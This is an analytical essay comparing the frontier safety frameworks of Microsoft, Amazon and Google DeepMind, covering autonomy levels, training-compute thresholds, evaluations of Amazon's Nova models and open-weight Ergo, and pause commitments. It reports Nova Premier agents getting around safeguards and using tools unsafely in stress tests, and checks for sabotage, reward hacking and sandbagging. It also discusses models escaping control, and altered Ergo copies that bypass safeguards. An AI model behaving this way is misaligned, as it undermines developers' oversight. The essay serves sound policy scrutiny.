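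Some security measures meant to prevent theft would also help against loss of control. For "critical" models, Microsoft expects to limit the bandwidth between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world, which would slow down both a thief and a model trying to copy itself. But Microsoft says only that such measures are "likely", and a model would have to reach "critical" on some other capability before they applied.

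### Advanced autonomy as a substitute

Advanced autonomy comes closest to a threshold for loss of control because it is the only rated capability that concerns what a model does by itself. A model that can't work for long without help would probably struggle to evade its developers for long. The top level also covers automated AI research, which Suleyman fears could start runaway improvement.

The levels are the same in both versions:

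| Level | What the model can do alone | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour | Ordinary AI rules |
| Medium | More complex tasks, including software work worth a few hours of human labour, but people have to step in when complex errors occur | Ordinary AI rules |
| High | A range of "generalist tasks" worth "multiple days" of human labour, correcting complex errors itself, *or* the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Further review and safeguards |
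| Critical | The whole of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour, greatly accelerating it | Further review and safeguards |

These levels measure what a model can do, not how it tends to behave. An obedient model that can work for a week counts as "high", while a deceptive one that can work for three hours counts as "medium" and needs no special safeguards, even though it might be the one that should be stopped.

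Microsoft's top two levels are also far apart. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Google once gave a doubling as its example of substantial acceleration, which was enough for a critical level. Under Microsoft's rules, a model with this effect would be "high" at most, because it would not have automated the whole process.

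### Have public models reached "high"?

METR's 50% time horizon, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gives a rough way to check how close the best models are to the "high" level. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks and then give the same tasks to a model. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

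*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. At eight hours a day, that is about 3.4 days of skilled work, which sounds like "multiple days' worth" of labour. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, a month after Microsoft first published its levels. The best models have therefore moved from roughly the border between "low" and "medium" to what looks like "high", while the table has stayed the same.

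This doesn't prove that they are at "high". The figure is for a 50% success rate, and few managers would say that an employee who fails at a job half the time can do it. Microsoft doesn't say how often a model has to succeed. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, while Microsoft writes of "generalist" tasks, and models are still weaker at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. And the 27-hour figure is for the best public models, not Microsoft's own.

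A model can also reach "high" through coding alone. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. That is close to Microsoft's wording, although those tasks are not the "vast majority" of what programmers do.

My own reading of "multiple days" would matter less if the trend continued, and so would anyone else's.

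If the best models' horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, it would reach 40 hours, a full work week, about two months after the November measurement.

A "high" rating would also be awkward for Microsoft, which has to bring the model back down to "medium" before deployment. With weapons, training the model to refuse reduces what a user can get out of it, but a coding agent that refused long tasks would be a poor product. Restricting the agent's permissions would make more sense, but the levels describe what a model is able to do, which permissions don't change. Microsoft lets assessors consider "system-level mitigations", so they could perhaps count such restrictions, but it doesn't explain how.

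### Which models the rules cover

Microsoft writes in the appendix that the framework governs "first party" development, meaning models that it builds itself. It also screens a model, its own or another company's, if it fine-tunes that model with more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. When it doesn't know how much computing power another developer used, Microsoft assumes 10²⁵ operations, the individual calculations that make up training. The threshold is then:

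10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

For comparison, Microsoft's own reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, uses 34.7 billion parameters at each step and learned from 33.55 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, before reinforcement learning, according to Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Microsoft would therefore have to use nearly half as much computing power to adapt an outside model as it used to pre-train its own. Ordinary fine-tuning takes a small fraction of that.

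Microsoft can sell other companies' models without screening or rating them under its framework, unless it retrains them on a very large scale. It offers OpenAI's models to customers of its Azure cloud service and uses them in products such as Copilot, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report. Azure also offers Anthropic's Claude, according to a blog post by IndiaNIC, a software company. These models are still subject to Microsoft's general AI rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic have safety frameworks of their own.

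The developer knows the model best and controls its training, so it can reasonably do much of the testing. But loss of control also depends on where a model runs, what it can access and who can switch it off, and the company that deploys it decides those things. Nadella's October essay is mostly about these controls. The agents in the attack on Hugging Face, Suleyman's favourite warning, were OpenAI's. If Microsoft deployed a similar model in its own products, the framework would probably not apply.

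### What Microsoft has reported about its own models

The technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 appeared in June 2026, four months after the current framework. In it, Microsoft AI says its testers ran more than 2,170 scenarios in which they tried to talk the model into breaking its rules, usually over five to ten turns of conversation. Microsoft's separate AI Red Team and outside firms then looked for further weaknesses, including in cyber misuse and mental health. The internal testing cut the success rate of attacks in the highest-priority areas by roughly 22%.

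Nearly all of this is about what people can get the model to say. The internal testers left out "agentic tool-use", although Microsoft had trained the model to write code and use tools on its own. Structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities, including uplift studies, were "out of scope for this release". A deeper assessment under the framework would need tests of this kind.

Leaving them out may not have broken Microsoft's rules, which require the deeper assessment only for models with frontier capabilities. Microsoft AI writes that MAI-Thinking-1 "does not lead the field". The model scored 46% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, compared with 75.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It may not even have needed screening. Its pre-training used 7 × 10²⁴ operations, below the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, although reinforcement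 learning added an unknown amount.

Outsiders have little evidence to tell which of these explanations applies. Microsoft promises in the framework to publish a model's risk classification, but Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* doesn't give one. The card's two-sentence safety section states that Microsoft built the model according to "Humanist Superintelligence principles" and refers readers to the technical report.

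The same explanations would be less convincing for Microsoft's newer models. In October 2026 it announced MAI-Base-2, which has 80 billion active parameters. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as 凤凰网 reports. If Microsoft trained it on as many tokens as its predecessor, the same rule of thumb gives about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's line. (Microsoft may have used more tokens or fewer.)

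A month later, Microsoft announced seven more models. They include MAI Code 2, meant for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which seems to be for security work, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026). Microsoft can use its tables to rate both coding and hacking, so published ratings for these two models would show much more about how it applies the framework than MAI-Thinking-1 does.

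### Is it more honest to leave the threshold blank?

In his November 2025 essay, Suleyman wrote that Microsoft wanted AI "within limits", not an unbounded entity "with high degrees of autonomy". The framework Microsoft published three months later requires staff to look more closely and add safeguards at certain levels of autonomy, but it doesn't set such limits. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reports that Suleyman has since called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. The framework covers that danger most directly at its "critical" level, when AI has already taken over the whole research process.

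Microsoft can reasonably defend the lack of a threshold. Suleyman says that nobody has a reassuring answer to how people could control a superintelligence, so a table of four levels might suggest knowledge that Microsoft doesn't have. Staff could trust a model more than they should because it passed a test against an invented threshold. Naming the risk and admitting that the methods aren't ready is more candid, and it lets outsiders see what is missing. The current framework also improves on the 2025 version, which did not list loss of control and was still in force when Suleyman published his essay.

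However, Microsoft accepts rough thresholds elsewhere. A model is "high" on weapons if it gives "meaningful uplift", which nobody can measure exactly either. Microsoft defends such qualitative thresholds as flexible enough for a young science. It could similarly have rated a model "high" on loss of control if it hides its actions from overseers in realistic tests. Google DeepMind's researchers had already published tests for stealth and situational awareness in 2025, which Microsoft could have built on.

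Google was in a similar position in September 2025, when it called its misalignment section "illustrative only". Seven months later it adopted a vague threshold that still requires a review when a model reaches it. Even a vague threshold can be better than none if it makes someone responsible for looking at the evidence.

The reply explains why Microsoft has no threshold, but not why it has no precautions in the meantime. A company doesn't need to measure how deceptive a model is in order to keep tamper-proof records, limit the model's permissions and make sure a person can shut it down. Nadella recommended all three precautions to other companies in October 2026.

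Microsoft's framework therefore falls further short of Suleyman's words than Google's does of Hassabis's. It names loss of control, the danger Suleyman stresses most, but has no threshold, established test or specific consequence for it. Microsoft appears not to have published a newer version, and its own rules require it to discuss improvements by February 2027. It could then require Nadella's precautions for its own highly autonomous models, even if it still didn't know how to measure loss of control.

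## Amazon's leaders and framework treat AI risk mainly as misuse

Amazon's leaders talk about AI risk less than Google's or Microsoft's do, and when they raise it they mostly mean how people might misuse the technology. Amazon's framework has the same emphasis. It sets no threshold for misalignment or loss of control, and its rule on AI research automation exists mainly because automation could lead to more dangerous weapons and hacking tools. Some of Amazon's researchers have written about misaligned models, but the framework's rules do not reflect their concern.

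### What Amazon's leaders have said

In his best-known warning about AI, Andy Jassy told staff in June 2025 that Amazon expected to need fewer corporate employees as it used more AI. A year later he reportedly warned US officials about Anthropic's models. Anthropic's Mythos had recently drawn attention for its hacking ability, so his warning could easily have been about hackers using them, and it doesn't establish that he fears models with aims of their own.

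In September 2026, while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for slower AI development, Amazon called for rigorous testing. Such testing could cover misuse, such as how much a model helps a terrorist, or the model's own behavior, such as whether it hides its actions from engineers. Amazon's published tests mostly cover misuse.

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chair, told Lex Fridman in December 2023 that powerful AI tools were much more likely to help people, or even save them, than to destroy them. He warned, however, that even specialised AI could produce very destructive weapons. Herrera (2026) reports in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* that Bezos invited customers to "fine-tune it, modify it" when Amazon released its Ergo model in December 2026.

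Matt Garman, who runs the cloud business Amazon Web Services (AWS), comes closest to discussing control with a remark about an "emergency brake". Peter DeSantis, the head of Amazon's AGI unit, seems to have said little about risk in public. None of these four appears to discuss misalignment or loss of control regularly, the way Hassabis and Suleyman do.

Pieter Abbeel is the exception. In 2024, shortly before joining Amazon, he co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*, with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The paper lists an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" among the risks. Anca Dragan, who later co-wrote Google's posts about its framework, was another author.

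Abbeel wrote this as an academic, so it isn't evidence of Amazon's views. But he now leads Frontier Model Research, which received most of Amazon's model-building resources when the company wound down its older Nova line in July 2026, according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026). The person in charge of Amazon's most capable model has therefore put his name to a graver statement about control than anything in the company's rules.

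### Three thresholds, all about misuse

Amazon defines its Critical Capability Thresholds as abilities that could cause significant public harm "if misused". By that definition, the framework doesn't cover a model that causes harm without being misused, however capable it is.

Amazon's weapons and cyber thresholds both assume that a person is in charge. The weapons threshold depends on whether a model could guide a non-expert. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it would enable a "moderately skilled" person, for example someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to find new, high-value software flaws and automate the work of exploiting them. For both thresholds, Amazon counts only the help that a model adds to existing tools and public research.

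The third threshold, for AI research automation, could in principle have covered misalignment. To reach it, a model has to be capable of three things:

1. It can replace human researchers.
2. It can fully automate the research, development *and* deployment of frontier models.
3. The models it produces would pose a severe risk, for example by speeding up work on more powerful weapons and hacking methods.

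The last condition makes research automation a route to the first two dangers. Amazon also mentions "other severe risks" when it explains why automation matters. Someone at the company could argue that these include a misaligned successor model, but the text doesn't require anyone to read it that way.

The threshold is also very high. A model that did nine-tenths of the work on Amazon's next model and quietly weakened the safety tests would not reach the threshold, because it would not have replaced the researchers, even though it might already have done the damage. Google's acceleration level could apply to such a model if research had sped up enough. Microsoft's "critical" level would not apply, but the model would probably count as "high" for autonomy.

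### Alignment as a way of refusing bad requests

Amazon's safeguards include alignment training, which it describes as training a model on examples and human feedback to follow Amazon's responsible AI policies. Amazon uses this training to protect against users who ask for dangerous help, and its framework has no rule for a model whose training hasn't worked.

Amazon's other safeguards are also meant to prevent misuse. The company filters the training data, screens the model's inputs and outputs, and tries to make the model's good behaviour survive hostile fine-tuning. The stated aim is to prevent the "elicitation" of a dangerous ability, a word that implies someone is trying to draw it out.

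Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure, describes the company's two main "control levers" over a model's behaviour as the training data and the filters on prompts and responses. Both act on what a model writes. They are less suited to an agent with access to files and accounts, because each command can look harmless even when the sequence is harmful. Asked how it handles incidents and emerging risks, Amazon gave misuse as its example.

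Some of Amazon's ordinary security measures would also help against a misaligned model. The company gives employees only the access their jobs require, watches for unusual patterns in what they open and requires two people for more sensitive operations. Google DeepMind's researchers recommend similar precautions for a model that might be working against its developers. But Amazon describes its measures as protection against people and doesn't commit to applying them to its own models.

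The framework's main consequence for crossing a threshold also applies only to public release. Amazon tests models during training and before deployment. If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon reports this to senior leaders, who decide whether to release it. But Amazon could keep using the model internally without breaking the rule.

### Whether the 2025 text is still in force

The February 2025 framework appears to be Amazon's latest. Staff were still using it in January 2026, when they published their evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite.

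California's SB 53 might have been expected to prompt an update to Amazon's framework. The law requires large frontier developers to publish such a document and update it every year, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, as Anthropic noted when it published its own framework to comply.

However, the law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Ergo may be too small. It uses 55 billion parameters for each token. By the same rule of thumb as for Microsoft's models, Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion tokens to reach that line:

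10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 55 billion) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴

That is roughly nine times as many as Microsoft used to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1. Reinforcement learning also counts, and Amazon may have trained larger models, so this doesn't settle whether the law covers the company.

Parts of the text are out of date. Amazon named its "AGI SF Lab" as one of its investments in AI safety, but Constantin reports that Amazon has since shut its AGI Lab, apparently the same one.

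### Nova Premier: worrying behaviour with no threshold to cross

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Amazon staff, goes further than the framework in explaining why research automation is dangerous. It describes cycles in which each model improves the next with little human oversight. Such cycles, "if misaligned", could provide "vectors for covert sabotage". The paper gives this as one of the reasons for Amazon's threshold, although the framework doesn't mention sabotage by models.

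They tested Premier's research ability on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning tasks, and described three in detail:

- **Repairing a damaged model.** Testers had corrupted the part that turns tokens into numbers. Premier worked out much of the model's hidden structure from error messages, but submitted a repair that crashed and earned no valid score.
- **Speeding up a training script.** It made sensible changes one at a time without managing to optimise the whole process.
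- **Rebuilding a language model from a short list of permitted operations.** After several failures it produced a working version with a loss, or prediction error, of about 7.84, no real improvement on where it had started.

METR reviewed six of these tasks and concluded that every solution either didn't work or was materially worse than the reference solution. That is strong evidence that Premier couldn't replace Amazon's researchers in mid-2025.

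A second test is more relevant to misalignment. One AI agent invented a scenario, and several copies of the model then had to cooperate or compete on a complex research goal, using realistic tools and with only part of the information. Other models judged whether the copies used tools unsafely, got around safeguards or ignored the rules of the exercise. Over 100 rounds, the judges flagged much more behaviour from Premier than from its predecessor:

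| Model | Agents flagged for review | Scenarios with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 17.4% | 33% |
| Nova Premier | 32.2% | 56% |

Krishna and colleagues attribute the increase to Premier's ability to handle more complex interactions. They add that, on review, nothing crossed the framework's critical thresholds.

This conclusion was almost inevitable because the threshold measures whether a model can take over the research process, and switching off a safeguard doesn't make an agent any more able to do that. The model could have stayed below the threshold even if the judges had flagged every agent in every round.

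The flags are weak evidence of misalignment, because the scenarios were fictional and designed to provoke bad behavior, and a flag meant only that something needed further review. Still, the flag rate nearly doubled as the model became more capable. A company worried about control would want a threshold for stopping to investigate, and Amazon has none.

METR also checked the scenarios for early signs of sabotage, strategic deception and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. It found none. But Amazon's content filters were running during the trials, and METR recommended repeating some trials with the filters off, because otherwise testers can't rule out "sandbagging", when a model performs below its real ability.

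### Nova 2.0 Lite: more on weapons, less on behaviour

Six months later, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, repeated the RE-Bench tests on a newer model. They describe its attempts but give no scores. Lite failed to repair the damaged model because it copied in weights of the wrong size. Through trial and error, it eventually found a valid way to speed up the training script. On the restricted language model task, it kept improving the design and overlooked the need to train the language model.

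METR again agreed that Lite had not reached the threshold. It relied mainly on transcripts and benchmark scores from Amazon, but Amazon also gave it information that helped rule out a severe underestimate of the model's abilities.

Amazon also told METR enough about internal deployment to put an upper limit on how long the company had used the model before releasing it. This matters because a capable model could spend months speeding up research before any outsider examined it. By sharing this information, Amazon did more than its framework requires.

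However, the second report contains less about the model's behaviour than the first. Krishna and colleagues mention multi-agent stress tests in their introduction but give no results, and METR's published statement covers only capability. Lite also powers Nova Act, Amazon's service for building agents that use websites. A tendency to get around safeguards would matter more in those agents than in a chatbot.

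Amazon expanded its testing for weapons risks over the same period. For Premier, an outside firm had experts score the model's answers to 120 questions. For Lite, the same firm ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants. The firm placed the model below Amazon's threshold overall but found that it meaningfully helped people plan radiological attacks. Amazon took this seriously enough to add stronger filters and more monitoring, which its rules didn't strictly require for a model below the threshold.

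### Ergo and the safeguards that stop working

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, reports that customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American company. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo as a software engineering model that can carry out long tasks autonomously, and compared it with its rivals on ability, speed and cost.

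The framework requires Amazon to publish information about a frontier model's safety evaluation in the model's launch documents, but a detailed report may take longer. Nova 2.0 Lite, for example, reached customers in early December 2025, and its evaluation appeared on 27 January.

Ergo is very unlikely to have reached the threshold for research automation. Amazon reports that Ergo scored 24.5 on FrontierML, a machine learning benchmark, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.5. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. If Google still needs people to steer research that uses stronger models, Ergo can't replace Amazon's researchers.

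Its position on hacking is harder for outsiders to judge, because a model that writes software well may also be good at finding flaws in it. On Amazon's internal coding test, Ergo beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and every open-weight model in the comparison.

The result of that evaluation matters more for Ergo than it did for Nova, because most of the framework's safeguards work only while Amazon controls access to the model:

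| Safeguard | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Still works, until someone trains the model on the missing material |
| Alignment training | Comes with the weights, but users can train it away |
| Resistance to hostile fine-tuning | Slows people down, though they can try as often as they like |
| Filters on prompts and responses | Work only where the company running the model chooses to use them |
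| Incident response | Amazon can change its own service but can't recall copies |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Has no purpose, since anyone can download them |

Amazon's licence forbids deliberately bypassing Ergo's safeguards. But altered versions that bypass them were circulating a day after the launch, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German article on the licence. Anyone who uses these versions breaches the licence, which gives Amazon legal grounds to act but doesn't take the versions out of circulation.

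Ergo's size gives some protection against misuse, because few people can run it at home. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of Nvidia's latest data-centre chips or eight older ones. But people can also rent access. By 3 December nine providers offered it, including Amazon's own Bedrock service, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Amazon has some influence over larger providers, because a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate contract to sell access. Amazon could use those contracts to require filters and monitoring.

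Under Amazon's framework, staff first measure the most a model can do and then, if it exceeds a threshold, check whether the safeguards reduce the danger enough. The second step has little value when the weights are public, because a determined attacker will remove the safeguards. Only the first step can provide much assurance, so a model should be clearly below the thresholds before its weights are released, with some margin for testers' mistakes and later improvements.

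The framework doesn't mention such a margin. In it, Amazon promises to re-evaluate a deployed model before making a major update, but outsiders can now update Ergo themselves. If someone fine-tuned Ergo past the cyber threshold, the rule wouldn't require Amazon to evaluate that version, and Amazon couldn't withdraw it.

Public weights also change what loss of control would look like. People often worry that a model will copy itself to outside computers, but Amazon already lets anyone copy Ergo to their own. Nobody can shut down every copy, and if researchers found that Ergo deceives its users, Amazon could only advise people to stop using it.

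This risk is tolerable with a model of Ergo's ability, and open weights have advantages. Independent researchers can examine the weights and test for deception without Amazon's permission. Customers can also switch off the copies they run at any time, and in that sense Amazon's claim that open weights put customers "in control of their AI" is true. For a much more capable model, letting each customer switch off their own copy would be a poor substitute for someone being able to switch off every copy.

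### Does the stake in Anthropic change the picture?

Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024. Its reasons may simply be commercial. Herrera describes hosting companies like Anthropic as a profitable business for Amazon, and a cloud provider has good reasons to back a large customer whatever it thinks about the long-term dangers. The investment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Amazon shares Anthropic's concern about misalignment, which Anthropic voices more openly than most developers.

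Amazon's stake in Anthropic doesn't fill the gap in Amazon's rules either. Amazon's framework covers models "developed by Amazon", so it doesn't apply to Claude, even when AWS sells access to it. Anthropic tests Claude under its own framework. This gives Amazon's customers some protection, but it doesn't show outsiders how Amazon would handle a misaligned model.

Amazon's framework has no plan for what to do if another company's model, running on Amazon's servers, begins acting against its developers' wishes. Amazon might have to help isolate the model or cut off its computing power. The omission is more serious because Amazon's own models trail the best ones, so the models on its servers that are most likely to become hard to control are other companies'. By Amazon's own figures, the Claude models are well ahead of Ergo on most tests. Microsoft's framework has much the same gap for the outside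 models Microsoft sells.

Jassy's reported warning about Anthropic's models is more credible because he had a financial reason to speak well of them, although Amazon also competes with Anthropic. Whatever danger he had in mind came from models that Amazon's framework doesn't cover.

### A close fit, with a reason to revise it

Of the three companies' frameworks, Amazon's most closely matches what its leaders say. Amazon's leaders seldom mention losing control of AI, and the framework has no rule about it. They talk about weapons, security and testing, and the company has thresholds for weapons and hacking, backed by substantial tests. Unlike Microsoft, which has come close to doing so, Amazon has not publicly promised to solve a problem that its rules don't cover.

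The match between Amazon's framework and its leaders' statements is better evidence of candour than of safety. Leaving out loss of control was normal when METR compared the industry's frameworks in December 2025, but Microsoft now lists it, so Amazon is the only one of these three companies that doesn't.

Amazon could have defended the omission in February 2025 by arguing that its models were too weak for the issue to be relevant. Premier's failures on research tasks a few months later support that argument. The argument is weaker now that Amazon advertises a model's ability to work from a single prompt with no human input.

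Besides its yearly review, Amazon promised to update the framework after "significant technological developments". An update could build on work by its staff, who have already named covert sabotage as a danger and built a simulation that counts how often agents get around safeguards. Amazon could set a maximum rate of confirmed violations and require an investigation before a model that exceeds it works on the company's own systems.

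## When each company says it would stop, and who decides

Only Microsoft promises in its framework to stop developing a model that it can't make safe enough. Google and Amazon promise not to release such a model, and Google also holds it back from some internal uses, but both can keep training it. Their leaders have talked about stopping too, but usually about the whole industry slowing down together rather than one company shelving a model.

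### What the leaders have said

In early 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause in frontier AI development. The Future of Life Institute discusses this statement alongside similar ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and calls all of them heavily conditioned. A pause would begin only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first. Nor did any of them define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would settle disputes. (The institute is summarising three positions at once, so Hassabis's own conditions may have been somewhat looser.)

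This tells people what Hassabis would agree to, but not what Google will do. The statement costs Google nothing until its competitors act.

Hassabis returned to the subject in September, after Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reprints Amodei's argument that spending more on safety is no longer enough, and that developers also have to slow the rate at which models improve so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Hassabis wrote that the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct" (*After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Hindustan Times, 2026).

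Endorsing a direction doesn't commit Google to a particular speed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have released them sooner, or made them more capable, if Hassabis had not been worried.

Suleyman's promise is firmer because it concerns Microsoft's own work and doesn't require anyone else to agree. He told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop work on any system that might "run away from us". But "might" is open to interpretation. The promise could apply to any serious attempt to build a superintelligence, since Suleyman thinks nobody has a reassuring way to control one, or only to a model that had already tried to escape.

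Amazon did not join the September call. The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all backed Amodei by the time Amazon responded, according to the Chinese news report *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (李, 2026). On 17 September, an Amazon spokesperson said, "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety." The company wanted developers to release models once they were ready and safe, after rigorous testing. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) reported that Amazon "stopped short of calling for an industry slowdown". The chief executives of Nvidia and Meta did not call for one either, and said that each company should assess and control its own risks.

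Amazon had commercial reasons to be cautious about slowing AI development. 李 reports that by April 2026 Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. A long slowdown could reduce that kind of demand. But Microsoft also sells computing power to AI developers, and its leaders supported slower development, so money alone doesn't explain the difference between the two companies.

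Two months later, as fears about rogue agents spread through the industry, Matt Garman of AWS wrote a blog post about AI safety. *Amazon's AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI* (Bensinger, 2026) quotes the post: "No one relies on the emergency brake as their main source of protection." Drivers rely on ordinary brakes, steering and suspension, and keep the emergency brake as a last resort. Garman wants developers to build AI systems the same way. He thinks an agent should have no more permissions than the person operating it, and that developers should monitor their models continuously and stress-test the controls on them.

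The analogy is partly right, because a company that waits until it needs to shut a model down has probably already made several mistakes. But carmakers still have to fit an emergency brake, and they test it. Garman's argument is a reason not to depend on stopping, but it leaves open when Amazon should stop.

Bensinger reports Garman as saying that responsible engineering might include halting production of new models, even while others release theirs with poor testing or weak safeguards. If the paraphrase is accurate, Garman was more willing than Hassabis to consider stopping alone, although he didn't promise to do so. His post also means that what Amazon's leaders say matches its framework a little less closely, because Amazon has no rule on halting production or limiting its own agents' permissions.

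### What the frameworks would stop

Suppose testers at each company discover, halfway through training, that a model has crossed one of the company's highest thresholds. They try every safeguard they have, but none reduces the risk enough.

Microsoft says it would "pause development and deployment" if it couldn't "sufficiently mitigate" a risk, until its safeguards had improved enough to deal with it. That could include the risk of losing control of a model, although Microsoft has no threshold for that danger. Microsoft has a fair chance of finding a problem in time, because it screens frontier models during and after pre-training, after post-training and before deployment. The clause is probably older than Suleyman's promise, since Microsoft doesn't list it among the changes it made in February 2026.

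Amazon would not deploy the model until it had found and applied further safeguards. The framework would not require staff who found the danger early to interrupt the training. In its report to the OECD, an intergovernmental body, Amazon also describes the commitment as applying safeguards before deployment.

Google DeepMind would not release the model without acceptable deployment safeguards. If the threshold concerned AI research or misalignment, the company would also require these safeguards for high-risk internal uses. It does not require them for "further development".

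Google applies this exemption for development only to its deployment safeguards. Its separate condition on security for the model's weights has no such exemption. Read literally, the framework wouldn't let Google accept the risk of training a model further if the weights were badly protected. It doesn't explain what would happen then, and Google has several easy ways to meet the condition.

The timing of assessments could also weaken Google's rule on internal use. Google commits to fully assessing a model's capabilities before its first external deployment. It also assesses various versions during development "as appropriate", but a model could be doing sensitive work inside the company before anyone has established that it crossed a threshold.

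In Seoul, all three companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case. Only Microsoft's framework includes both commitments.

There is a good reason to let development continue: engineers usually make a model safer by training it further, so a complete freeze could leave them with a dangerous model and no permission to fix it. Researchers may also need to study the model to learn which safeguards work. These reasons justify safety work on the model, but not making it more capable in the meantime, and Google could have exempted the safety work alone. Microsoft has the opposite problem, because it promises to pause "development" without explaining whether staff could still do the work needed to end the pause.

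### Has Google weakened a promise to pause?

The Future of Life Institute accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or abandoning pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line. Its reviewers call this a "moving goalpost", and it urges Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding". (The institute did not grade Microsoft or Amazon.)

Google's documents partly support the charge, since they show that during 2025 the company moved away from the idea of pausing development. Version 2.0, from February, mentioned possibly putting development on hold. Version 3.0, from September, stated that Google DeepMind's requirements for deployment safeguards did not apply to further development.

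But the earlier sentence described a hold only as a possibility. Google gave up an option, which is less serious than breaking a firm promise to stop.

The April 2026 revision did not weaken the position further, and it tightened some of the conditions around it:

- **Development.** Google kept the exemption from version 3.0.
- **Conditions for accepting risk.** In version 3.0, Google introduced them with the words "for example", which left room to accept a risk on other grounds. It removed those words in version 3.1.
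- **Misalignment.** Google added the conditions that version 3.0 lacked.
- **Misuse.** Google now spells out that its deployment safeguards for misuse aren't required for internal deployment either.

None of the three companies has a conditional clause that would match Hassabis's statement. Google, for example, could commit to pausing development if certain competitors verifiably do the same. This would require little of Google today and would give those competitors a reason to make the same promise.

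### Grounds for going ahead

Each framework also lets its company proceed, under some conditions, with a model that has crossed a threshold. Those conditions can depend on how well the safeguards work, what competitors do, or how useful the model is.

Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each of its critical thresholds but can accept less. It may judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds what others apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. It may also decide that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the dangers, in which case protecting them from theft would be pointless. Google could use either reason even for a model that could fully automate AI research, though the second is hard to imagine given its own warnings about such a model.

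When Google decides whether to release a model that people could misuse, it also considers other companies' models. It reasons that its own release adds little risk if a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Google doesn't list this consideration for AI research or misalignment. The difference makes sense, because a terrorist who can already get help from several models gains little from another, while each additional model that might escape its company's control adds another chance for something to go wrong.

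Microsoft makes a similar comparison earlier, when its staff rate a model's danger. They consider how much the model adds beyond existing tools, including open-weight models. A model could therefore get a lower rating as competing models become more dangerous. Amazon builds the same comparison into its thresholds for weapons and hacking.

Microsoft's staff can recommend a model for deployment only if its risk has already come down to low or medium and its safeguards allow a secure deployment. They must also argue that its "marginal benefits" outweigh any residual risk, but they can't use those benefits to justify deploying a model still rated "high". Under Google's clause on open weights, by contrast, the benefits can take the place of the recommended security.

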